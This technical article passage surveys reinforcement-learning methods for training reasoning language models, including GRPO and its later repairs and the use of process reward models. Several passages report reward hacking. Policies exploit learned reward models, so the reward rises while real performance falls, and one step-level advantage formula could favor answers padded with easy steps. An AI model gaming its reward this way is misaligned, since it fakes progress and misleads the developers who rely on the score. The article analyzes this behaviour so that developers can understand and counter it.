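*VAPO* traces part of PPO's failure to how developers usually initialize the value network. They copy it from a reward model, which learned to score only finished answers, so its estimates for unfinished ones start out biased. ByteDance first trained the value network on answers from a fixed policy until its predictions were accurate. It then used λ = 1 to train the value network and a λ that depends on answer length to train the policy:

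λ = 1 − 1/(α · length)

If α is 0.05, for example, λ is 0.9 for a 200-token answer and 0.998 for a 10,000-token answer. The final reward therefore keeps a useful weight in long answers.

VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO doesn't come only from the value network, because VAPO also added an SFT-style loss on correct answers. It also borrowed GRPO's practice of sampling several answers to each question. Still, the result shows that GRPO is not the best algorithm in every setting.

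### Cohere's simpler alternative

In the same month as DeepSeekMath, researchers at the AI company Cohere also concluded that the value network was unnecessary. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argued that PPO was designed for models that start from random weights, where a single large update can ruin training. A pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens, so it needs less protection from large updates.

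Their experiments supported this. With learned reward models and base models such as Llama 7B, PPO's reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference. REINFORCE, a much older algorithm without a value network, had a win rate 3.2% to 20.3% higher than PPO's.

The version they recommended, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers:

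A_i = r_i − (average reward of the other G − 1 answers)

For eight answers with two correct, this gives 1 − 1/7 = +0.86 for each correct answer and 0 − 2/7 = −0.29 for each wrong one. Each correct answer counts three times as much as each wrong one, as in GRPO, because the two formulas differ only by a constant factor within any one group. GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which later researchers criticized, changes how much each question counts relative to others. Lambert observes that the other main differences are where the KL penalty goes and whether the algorithm clips the ratio.

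RLOO beat PPO, DPO and RAFT on every dataset and model that Ahmadian and colleagues tested. The underlying idea of comparing responses within a group dates from 2019, before Cohere's and DeepSeek's work. DeepSeek's distinctive contribution was to combine a very similar estimate with verifiable rewards on a much larger model.

### Adoption by other developers

Alibaba used GRPO for Qwen2.5 before R1 was released. The larger Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, followed a multi-stage recipe that Lambert compares to R1's. Mistral AI trained Magistral, its 2025 reasoning model, with a modified GRPO that dropped the KL penalty, raised the upper clipping limit and normalized advantages across the whole batch instead of within each group.

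Moonshot introduced Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. It trained the model with its own policy-optimization objective instead of GRPO and got results similar to R1's. Lambert describes the training as similar to PPO and GRPO, and emphasizes that Moonshot also scheduled problems by difficulty, filtered them during training and gradually allowed longer answers.

DeepSeek continued to use GRPO. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used it for V4's specialist models, with settings close to those of its earlier work. DeepSeek also trained specialists for different levels of reasoning effort by varying the length penalty and the maximum context during RL. But GRPO had a narrower role than in V3.2, because distillation replaced the final GRPO run on mixed tasks.

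### The algorithm, the rewards or the base model?

The strongest evidence for the importance of verifiable rewards comes from R1, because DeepSeek used GRPO with both verifiable rewards and learned reward models. With verifiable, rule-based rewards, R1-Zero was still improving after more than 10,000 steps. GRPO did not prevent the policy from exploiting reward models for human preferences in longer runs, so DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. In one case of such exploitation, the reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces programming problems got worse.

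GRPO's results also depended on the base model. DeepSeek first tried RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve, but the 32-billion-parameter model reached only 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero.

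Suitable pretraining can probably make up for some lack of size. In another of Guo and colleagues' experiments, RL raised Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialized in mathematics, to 22.3% on AIME 2024, while Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. V3's base model also had the advantage of pretraining data that contained many examples of mathematical and programming reasoning, and some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. Qwen2-Math came out before o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, so a base model doesn't need to have seen o1's output to benefit from RL.

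Lambert thinks RL for reasoning became practical only with base models from about 2024 onward, although researchers had explored its main ideas earlier. Guo and colleagues attribute R1's success to hard questions, a reliable way to check answers, enough compute and a base model that already had the potential to reason. They too give little weight to the choice of algorithm.

GRPO was probably not necessary, given the results from PPO and Kimi k1.5. But the choice of algorithm still mattered, since plain PPO scored only 5 in ByteDance's test. GRPO probably helped mainly by making reinforcement learning easier to get right, because it removed a large network that took a lot of compute to train and was easy to set up badly. That advantage held from 7 billion parameters to more than a trillion, even though DeepSeek changed the reward, the starting point and most of the original settings.

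## Repairs to GRPO in large training runs

Developers who used GRPO in larger and longer runs met several failures that the DeepSeekMath experiment had not shown. Between March and December 2025 they published a series of repairs, most of which change one part of GRPO's objective. For one question with G answers, and leaving out the KL penalty, the quantity to maximize is:

(1/G) · Σ over answers of [ (1/length) · Σ over tokens of min(w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) ]

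A is the answer's advantage, and w is PPO's probability ratio for a token, also called the importance ratio. As in PPO, a token stops contributing to the update once w moves outside the band around 1 in the direction the advantage favors.

### Length bias and difficulty bias

In GRPO training, answers often keep getting longer after accuracy has nearly stopped improving. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced part of this growth to GRPO's division of each answer's loss by its length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a penalty of 0.0058 in a 100-token answer but only 0.00058 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and among right answers it favors short ones. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined,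 so the bias did not begin with GRPO.

They also objected to dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because this changes how much each question counts. With right-or-wrong rewards, a question's total weight is proportional to the standard deviation with the division and to its square without it. With the division, a question the model gets right once in eight attempts has 66% of the weight of one it gets right half the time, compared with 44% without it. The division therefore raises the relative weight of very hard and very easy questions, though they still count for less than questions of medium difficulty.

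Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right") removes both divisions and uses a constant, such as the maximum answer length, in place of the actual length. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on MATH questions, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy. With Llama 3.2 3B, plain GRPO raised both accuracy and length, which could easily be mistaken for the model learning to reason at length. Some of the growth in R1-Zero's answers may have the same cause.

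The case against dividing by the standard deviation is weaker. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated training on 6,000 questions, each represented by a single probability of success. GRPO made relatively faster progress on the hardest questions and raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 99% within 150 steps. A developer who wants progress on hard problems might welcome this bias. However, the simulation leaves out any effect that training on one question has on others. In a test at Meta with an 8-billion-parameter model, dividing by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or by neither gave similar results.

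DeepSeek followed half of the advice in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), where the objective no longer divides by the standard deviation but still divides by length. DeepSeek also used a length penalty in the reward for reasoning and agent tasks, which may offset the bias toward long wrong answers.

### Lost diversity and questions without signal

When researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results on Qwen2.5-32B, their plain GRPO run reached only 30% on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's 47%. *DAPO* (2025) describes problems with the run: the model's entropy fell quickly, and the answers in some groups became nearly identical.

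DAPO argues that the upper clipping limit mostly restricts unlikely tokens. With the usual limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise almost to 1 without being clipped, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before it stops contributing to the update. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.8. This small difference compounds because the limits apply to the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which resets to 1 with each new batch of samples. After ten batches at the limit, the unlikely token could reach a probability of about 0.12 instead of 0.06. DeepSeek had loosened clipping far more for R1.

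The second problem is that GRPO learns nothing from groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. The number of these groups grows as the model improves, so each batch contains less to learn from. DAPO discards them and keeps sampling until it fills the batch with groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

It also gives all tokens in a group equal weight, which removes the length bias that Liu and colleagues described. It no longer treats answers cut off at the maximum length as simply wrong, since the reasoning up to that point may have been sound. Instead, it discourages very long answers with a penalty that grows gradually near the limit. The table shows the AIME 2024 score, in percent, as the team added each change to the previous ones.

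| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Leave cut-off answers out of the loss | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Give all tokens equal weight | 42 |
| Replace questions without mixed results | 50 |

Of the 20 points gained, 17 came from changing which answers count and how the long ones are scored. The higher clipping limit, which became a common default, added 2. The order of the changes may affect these numbers, and gains of a point or two could be due to chance.

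Several later runs besides Mistral's Magistral used parts of DAPO. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a prolonged training run that used DAPO's higher clipping limit and question filtering to keep entropy from collapsing.

### Unstable ratios in mixture-of-experts models

Alibaba's Qwen team had a more serious problem, because its GRPO runs on large models sometimes collapsed and did not recover even when restarted from an earlier checkpoint with new settings. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the importance ratio. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A single update to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token, changed roughly 10% of the experts chosen for the same text. A token's probability can then jump because it passed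 through different experts, even if the model has learned little about that token.

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) replaces the ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole answer:

- Token-level ratio in GRPO: w_t = π(token t) / π_old(token t)
- Sequence-level ratio in GSPO: s = (π(answer) / π_old(answer))^(1/length) = exp(average of log w_t)

GSPO's sequence ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so high and low ratios offset each other. Take a four-token answer with ratios of 2, 0.5, 1.1 and 0.9. If the answer is right, GRPO drops the first token because its ratio is too high, and weights the other three by 0.5, 1.1 and 0.9. GSPO weights all four by the sequence ratio, which is 0.9975.

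The 1/length exponent keeps the ratio manageable for long answers. Without it, if every token of a 10,000-token answer became 0.1% more probable, the ratio would be about 22,000. The exponent also keeps s very close to 1, so the clipping band must be narrow. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 to 1.0004, because a band of 0.8 to 1.2 would almost never take effect. When s leaves the band in the direction the advantage favors, GSPO drops the whole answer from the update.

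Alibaba's researchers tested GSPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, splitting each batch of answers into four parts for successive updates. GRPO failed to converge properly unless they recorded which experts each token had used and forced the same choice during training, which is called routing replay. Even with replay and a carefully tuned clipping range, GRPO learned more slowly on mathematics and programming than GSPO did without replay, although GSPO's clipping excluded about a hundred times as many tokens from the updates. Alibaba used GSPO for the Qwen3 models it released in mid-2025.

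GSPO's new ratio may matter more for deciding what to discard than for weighting what remains. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained the same Qwen model with GSPO's clipping but without its weights, and the learning curves mostly overlapped with those of the full method. This makes sense because weights so close to 1 can hardly change an update.

### Rare tokens lost to clipping

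The Chinese developer MiniMax found that GRPO did not get its model M1 to write long reasoning. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) attributes this to the clipping of tokens such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark the point where reasoning changes course. The base model gave these tokens low probabilities, so a single update could multiply their probabilities by more than the clipping limit allowed. They then contributed only to the first of the 16 updates MiniMax made on each batch. Raising the limit, as DAPO does, helped less than MiniMax had hoped.

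Its alternative, CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimization), limits the weight of a token but never drops the token. For each token the update follows:

min(w, cap) · A · (gradient of the token's log-probability)

Suppose a token in a right answer rises from a probability of 0.01 to 0.03, so w, the ratio of new to old probability, is 3. GRPO with a limit of 1.2 drops the token from the gradient for the rest of the batch. CISPO with a cap of 2 continues to raise the token's probability, with a weight of 2. The cap makes the gradient slightly biased, but every token still contributes to it. MiniMax tuned only the upper cap and set no effective lower limit.

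MiniMax compared the algorithms on Qwen2.5-32B, using DAPO's training data, and CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many steps. The company then used CISPO for M1's full reinforcement learning run, which took three weeks on 512 processors. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) shows that MiniMax kept CISPO for its next generation of models. In their training, each action an agent takes is a separate sample, together with what the agent had seen up to then.

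Meta, which had invented none of these methods, ran a more informative test. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared the losses on a dense model with 8 billion parameters. GSPO and CISPO both reached a much higher estimated ceiling on held-out mathematics problems than DAPO's loss did, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training. But after combining CISPO with several other improvements, they switched back to DAPO's loss and found that training was less efficient but reached nearly the same ceiling. CISPO's advantage in final performance therefore seems to depend on what other problems the run has. They still preferred CISPO because it was much less sensitive to the clipping setting.

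### Different engines, stale samples and a biased penalty

The ratio w should be exactly 1 before the first update on a batch. It often isn't, because developers generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. The two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even when the weights are identical.

This prevented MiniMax's reward from rising. The company traced most of the discrepancy to the model's output layer and switched that layer to more precise 32-bit numbers. The correlation between the two programs' probabilities rose from about 0.9 to 0.99, and training began to work.

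DeepSeek made four changes to GRPO for V3.2 to deal with such mismatches and with samples from outdated policies. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the benefits of these changes but gives no measurements of what each contributed.

**Wrong answers that have drifted.** DeepSeek ignores a wrong answer if the current policy has become much less likely to write it than the sampling policy was. It drops the answer when:

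(1/length) · Σ over tokens of log(π_old / π) > δ

The left side is the negative logarithm of GSPO's sequence ratio. DeepSeek's test for discarding a wrong answer is therefore nearly the same as Alibaba's, but DeepSeek kept token-level ratios for everything else. DeepSeek takes π_old directly from the generating program, so the test catches mismatch between the generation and training engines as well as staleness.

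DeepSeek records which experts each token is routed to during generation and uses the same routing in training. It has done this since the March 2025 version of V3, released four months before Alibaba published GSPO, and calls this practice crucial for stability.

**Truncated sampling.** Developers often exclude very unlikely tokens when they generate answers. If the remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.45 appears 50% of the time. The training program still counts the excluded tokens, so it computes a ratio of 0.45 to 0.5, or 0.9, before any learning has taken place. DeepSeek stores the list of excluded tokens and applies it in training too.

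**The KL penalty.** GRPO's penalty for each token, ref/π − log(ref/π) − 1, pulls the token's log-probability back up with a strength of ref/π − 1, which has no upper limit. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.001, the strength is 499, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. DeepSeek multiplies the penalty by π/π_old, which changes the strength to:

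(π/π_old) · log(ref/π)

In the example, if the policy hasn't changed since it generated the answer, this is 6.2. The correction also makes the gradient of the penalty unbiased.

### Where the repairs conflict

| Method | Divides by standard deviation | Divides by each answer's length | What it clips or drops | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Single tokens | Yes |
| Dr. GRPO | No | No | Single tokens | No |
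| DAPO | Yes | No | Single tokens, with a higher upper limit | No |
| GSPO | Yes | Yes | Whole answers | Not specified |
| CISPO | Yes | No | Nothing, but caps weights | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | Yes | Single tokens and drifted wrong answers | Yes, corrected |

GSPO's 1/length exponent affects the gradient in the same way as GRPO's division by length, so two of the methods used in the largest models retain the bias that Dr. GRPO and DAPO were designed to remove. Either the bias does little harm at that scale or other measures, such as length penalties, control it.

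The arguments against the KL penalty come mainly from training on mathematics problems, where a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point and a fixed check of the answer gives it little to exploit. Dropping the penalty also frees the memory that the reference model would occupy. DeepSeek also found that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics, but its run included general tasks scored by a generative reward model, where the policy has more room to exploit mistakes in the score. It isn't settled whether such tasks require a penalty, because MiniMax trained M1 on them too and used none.

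Developers also disagree about routing replay. Alibaba objected that it takes extra memory and communication and can limit what the model learns. *PR2* (2026) makes the second objection more specific, arguing that replay may keep updates from reaching experts that the router would soon start to use. *Router Drift Control* (2026) also analyzes the gradient bias that replay introduces. By contrast, *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) argues that replay lets developers optimize a mixture-of-experts model much like an ordinary one. According to that paper, replaying the experts chosen in the training program addresses stale samples, while replaying those chosen in the generating program, as DeepSeek does, also addresses engine mismatch.

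### Poor results in a small controlled test

GSPO and CISPO did badly in Li's controlled study, which used small, dense Qwen 2.5 models. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 |
| Token-level GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 |

CISPO's scores almost certainly reflect a broken setup. Li clipped the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, whereas MiniMax set no effective lower limit and tuned the upper one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example configuration for the TRL training library with an upper setting of 5. In Li's runs, 73% to 85% of tokens fell outside the band and the KL divergence was not a valid number. A narrow band alone wouldn't explain this, because CISPO keeps updating on tokens whose weights it has capped, so a numerical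 or programming error seems more likely.

GSPO's result is harder to explain. Li took its 1.5-billion-parameter score, like CISPO's, from a checkpoint after the first of three passes over the data, so more training might have narrowed the gap. Li lists no clipping range for GSPO, and a range suited to Alibaba's long answers could be far too strict for answers to grade-school problems. If token ratios vary independently, their average over 200 tokens varies about seven times as much as their average over 10,000, so many more answers would fall outside the range. That would be consistent with the 0.5-billion-parameter model barely improving on its starting score. But if the range was too wide, GSPO would have behaved much like plain REINFORCE, which worked well in Cohere's experiments, so default settings are only a possible explanation.

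The lack of separate experts can't be the main reason, because both losses worked well on Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, which had none either.

### Which problems needed a large run to appear

GRPO's length bias follows from its formula, so finding it did not require a large training run. Liu and colleagues demonstrated it in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reached the same conclusion in a separate analysis two months later.

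The clipping problems could not have appeared in DeepSeekMath, which made only one update per batch. Large runs reuse each batch to save time. Alibaba made 4 updates per batch in its GSPO test, and ByteDance and MiniMax each made 16. The problems were therefore absent from DeepSeekMath more because its samples were fresh than because its model was small. Meta let its samples become up to 8 updates old and found clear differences between the loss functions in a model with only 8 billion parameters.

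CISPO returns to a REINFORCE objective and caps the importance-sampling ratio. Cohere had partly anticipated this fix in small experiments, where REINFORCE did well without PPO's clipping.

Most academic groups train dense models, which have no experts and so can't have routing failures. Lambert points out that GSPO and CISPO both came from organizations applying reinforcement learning to large mixture-of-experts models, which are known for numerical problems. But Alibaba's test model was small by frontier standards, so architecture may matter more than size here too.

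Engine mismatch seems to affect smaller models as well as large ones. Khatri and colleagues report that 32-bit precision in the output layer brought large gains for GRPO-style losses, even on their 8-billion-parameter model. MiniMax did not see the mismatch in smaller dense models with ordinary attention, which suggests a problem of scale. But in smaller models it may only lower the final score, which is much harder to notice than a reward that never rises.

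## Process reward models

GRPO with one reward per answer gives every token in a correct answer the same credit, including the tokens in wrong steps. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step instead. PRMs did well in experiments at DeepMind, OpenAI and DeepSeek between 2022 and 2024, but in January 2025 DeepSeek listed them among its unsuccessful attempts for R1. Its objections were mainly to using a PRM as the reward in large-scale reinforcement learning, and they apply much less to using one to choose among finished answers or to filter training data.

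### Step scores and outcome scores

A model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked their model how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model correctly worked out that he uses 6 a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get the right answer, 12.

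Suppose another solution has the same first step but adds 2 instead of multiplying by 2, and ends with 8. An outcome score is 1 for the solution that ends with 12 and 0 for the one that ends with 8. Someone grading the steps would mark the first step right and the second wrong in both.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the two kinds of reward model by what they read and predict:

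- An outcome reward model reads the question and the whole solution, and predicts the probability that the final answer is correct.
- A PRM reads the question, the earlier steps and the current step, and predicts the probability that the current step is correct.

Training a PRM requires a label for every step. People can supply these labels, or a model can write several continuations from each step, and the share that reach the known right answer becomes the label. Here are both methods applied to the mask problem, with made-up numbers for the continuations.

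| Step | Label from a person | Continuations that end in 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | Right | 7 of 8 |
| "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | Wrong | 8 of 8 |
| 6 + 2 = 8 masks in two days | Wrong | 0 of 8 |

A soft label is the share of continuations that end correctly. A hard label is 1 if at least one continuation ends correctly and 0 if none does. Under both, the nonsensical step about two days in a day counts as good, because the labels only measure whether continuations from that step can still reach the right answer.

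A developer also has to combine the step scores into one number to rank whole solutions. Multiplying them gives the probability that every step is right, if the steps are independent, but it penalizes long solutions. If every step scores 0.98, a 5-step solution gets 0.90 and a 20-step solution gets 0.67. Taking the lowest step score instead gives 0.98 for both.

### Human labels at DeepMind and OpenAI

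Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison of step and outcome feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the grade-school problems in GSM8K. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which produced 9,856 step labels.

The team used the reward models to choose among 96 sampled solutions and to do reinforcement learning through repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning. With the outcome model, it sampled whole solutions and kept the best, while with the PRM it sampled 96 candidates for each step and continued from the best one. The table gives error rates in percent, and its last column counts only problems with a correct final answer.

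| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Mistakes in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| SFT | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| SFT | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| STaR-style loop, no SFT | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| SFT, then RL with outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| SFT, then RL with PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

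The PRM was hardly better than the outcome reward model. The estimates of reasoning mistakes are also noisy. For SFT with the PRM, the rate is 0.5% if both raters have to find a mistake and 6.5% if one is enough. When the models gave a single answer without reranking, the model trained with the outcome reward model had fewer wrong answers than the one trained with the PRM, 31.2% against 34.4%.

A likely reason is that the outcome reward model had learned to check steps without step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer. Training directly on final answers,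 as in the STaR-style loop, left far more faulty reasoning.

OpenAI got a clearer result on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned reward models from the GPT-4 base model and collected about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. They released the labels as PRM800K.

Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the dataset they stopped at the first negative step. A reward model learns little from obvious errors, so the team mostly showed labelers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. The PRM had misjudged at least one step in each of these. In a test with smaller models, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

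The researchers then sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* reports that the PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On recent exam and competition questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the PRM scored 72.9% and the outcome reward model scored 63.8%.

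These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the data could explain part of the gap. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with models that had about 200 times less pretraining compute, and used the large PRM instead of people to label the solutions. When models were trained on identical solutions, those given step labels beat those given outcome labels at every dataset size. The researchers' explanation is that most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a model learns little from a label that only marks a solution as wrong. A step label also shows where the error is. They think DeepMind saw no such advantage because it had few step labels, and their own curves suggest that a small number of step labels works about as well as a large number of outcome labels.

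Lightman and colleagues chose not to train the model that wrote the solutions with reinforcement learning. The best-known result in favor of PRMs is therefore about choosing among answers and doesn't show that a PRM makes a good training reward.

### What continuation labels measure

Human labels for reasoning steps are expensive and not very reliable. For its PRM800K dataset, OpenAI admitted only labelers who agreed with its researchers on at least 75% of a set of screening questions, but DeepSeek's Shao and colleagues still estimated that about 20% of the labels were wrong.

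*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), by a team that included researchers from DeepSeek and Peking University, replaced human labels of solution steps with automatic ones. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight continuations from each step, and the step got a hard label, good if at least one continuation reached the correct answer and bad otherwise. This gave the team labels for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

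Choosing among 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the *Math-Shepherd* PRM picked correct solutions for 44.5% of a 500-problem MATH test, compared with 40.4% for the outcome reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote. With DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model, the PRM's lead over a majority vote was only 1.6 points. A PRM trained on continuation labels also beat one trained on PRM800K, but this is weak evidence that continuations make better labels than people do. GPT-4 had written the solutions in PRM800K, which differed from the Llama-based solutions in the test, and the *Math-Shepherd* dataset was four times as large.

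To measure label quality, the researchers graded 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter model writing four continuations per step, 86% of the hard labels were right. Adding more continuations made the labels worse, because a step counts as good if even one continuation succeeds, and more attempts give a wrong step more chances to pass. If the model recovers from a wrong step in 10% of its attempts, at least one of four continuations succeeds 34% of the time, and at least one of eight succeeds 57% of the time.

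Hard problems produce the opposite error. If the model reaches the right answer from a correct step only 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight continuations fail and the step is labeled bad. The label therefore depends on the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the model writing the continuations, as well as on the step. Soft labels came closer to human labels as the number of continuations grew, but PRMs trained on soft and hard labels performed about equally well.

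In a 2025 paper on the lessons of developing PRMs, Alibaba's Qwen team found that continuation labels, which estimate the chance of future success, trained worse PRMs than labels from people or from a language model that judged the steps. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists two pitfalls that the Qwen paper analyzes: bias in these estimates and overfitting to best-of-N tests, in which a reward model picks one of N answers.

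In the mask problem, a PRM that correctly rejects the solution with "2 days in a day" is penalized by a best-of-N test because the solution's final answer is right. A PRM that accepts bad steps can therefore score higher. To deal with unreliable labels, the Qwen team used consensus filtering, which keeps a solution for training only if the continuations and the judge model agree on where the error is.

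### Step-level rewards in PPO and GRPO

*Math-Shepherd* also tested its PRM as a training reward, in a version of PPO that gives a reward at the end of each reasoning step. Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% for PPO with an outcome reward model. On MATH it rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3%. Llama 2 7B showed similar gains.

Two months later, Shao and colleagues adapted the idea to GRPO for DeepSeekMath. A PRM scores every step of every answer in the group. The algorithm subtracts the mean of all these step scores from each one and divides by their standard deviation. The advantage of a token is then:

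A = sum of the normalized scores of the token's own step and all later steps

If an answer has three steps with normalized scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −1.5, the tokens in those steps get advantages of −0.5, −1.0 and −1.5. Training discourages the two good steps because a bad one follows them, but it discourages the bad step most.

With the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the model, step-level rewards beat outcome rewards on both benchmarks. But the formula has a weakness, because it adds up scores over steps. The first of six steps that each score 0.5 above average gets an advantage of 3.0, while the first of two such steps gets only 1.0. Training could therefore favor answers padded with easy steps that are sure to score well.

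Both experiments used a learned model for the outcome reward. Neither compared a PRM with reinforcement learning that checks the final answer directly, the method DeepSeek chose for R1-Zero.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on PRMs for R1

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, describes the reasons DeepSeek gave for dropping PRMs early in its work on R1.

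Process reward models are hard to apply to general reasoning partly because steps are hard to define. OpenAI had avoided this problem by training its model to write one step per line. Steps are harder to separate in long reasoning, where the model often tries an approach, rechecks it and goes back. DeepMind's labels counted every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, a rule that would penalize R1 for finding and fixing its mistakes.

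It is also hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Evidence for this is that PRM800K's labels are noisy and continuation labels are biased, even on short solutions to school and competition problems.

Finally, DeepSeek objected that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that countering this requires a pipeline to retrain the reward model. "Inevitably" is strong, but *Math-Shepherd* had already found a related problem on a small scale. The table shows the percentage of the 500-problem MATH test that Mistral 7B solved when different methods chose among 256 solutions.

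| How the answer was chosen | Before PPO | After PPO with the PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 35.1 | 42.3 |
| Outcome reward model | 36.4 | 41.3 |
| PRM | 37.3 | 41.1 |
| Majority vote weighted by the PRM | 38.3 | 43.5 |

Before PPO, the PRM beat a majority vote. Afterward it did slightly worse than the vote, and the researchers concluded that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved policy. But the gap was only six problems out of 500, and the PRM stayed ahead on GSM8K. For DeepSeekMath, Shao and colleagues had retrained the reward model on the policy's new answers, mixed with 10% of the old data, and saw a clear improvement in the first round. So retraining can work, but a developer might have to do it many times in a run as long as R1-Zero's.

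DeepSeek also abandoned Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many partial solutions and expands the promising ones. One reason was that it is hard to train a model to estimate how promising a partial solution is, a difficulty similar to that of training a PRM.

DeepSeek acknowledged that a process reward model (PRM) is good at reranking a model's answers and can help guide a search, but judged that these advantages did not justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It listed its reasons without reporting an ablation, so outsiders can't tell how good its PRMs were or how much they fell short.

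Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 also did without a PRM, a value network or tree search, and its results were similar to R1's. The two models are strong evidence that a frontier reasoning model doesn't need step-level rewards. Neither developer published an experiment that settles whether such rewards would have made either model better.

### Choosing answers and filtering data

Using a PRM to select among finished answers gives a model fewer opportunities to exploit the PRM's mistakes than reinforcement learning does. Picking the best of OpenAI's 1,860 solutions moves the output at most 6.5 nats from what the model normally writes, according to the formula for rejection sampling. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the previous one and can exploit the same mistake further.

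In *Math-Shepherd*'s tests, 7-billion-parameter reward models selected worse answers as the number of candidates increased, while 70-billion-parameter ones selected better answers. Using a small reward model to select among a large model's answers also gave lower accuracy than a majority vote. This makes PRMs awkward for a frontier developer, which needs a reward model about as capable as its best policy.

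*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing PRMs usually fail to generalize to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticize each step. OpenAI's PRM still performed well on new exam questions, but it was built on GPT-4 and most of those exams were no harder than MATH.

For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta trained outcome and step-level reward models to remove solutions with wrong intermediate steps before fine-tuning. For harder prompts, it used the step-level models to guide a tree search for valid solutions. DeepSeek dropped both step-level reward models and tree search six months later, but Meta had used them to prepare training data, not as a reward. Filtering can tolerate an imperfect PRM because if the PRM wrongly rejects a solution, the developer loses one example and can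 sample another.

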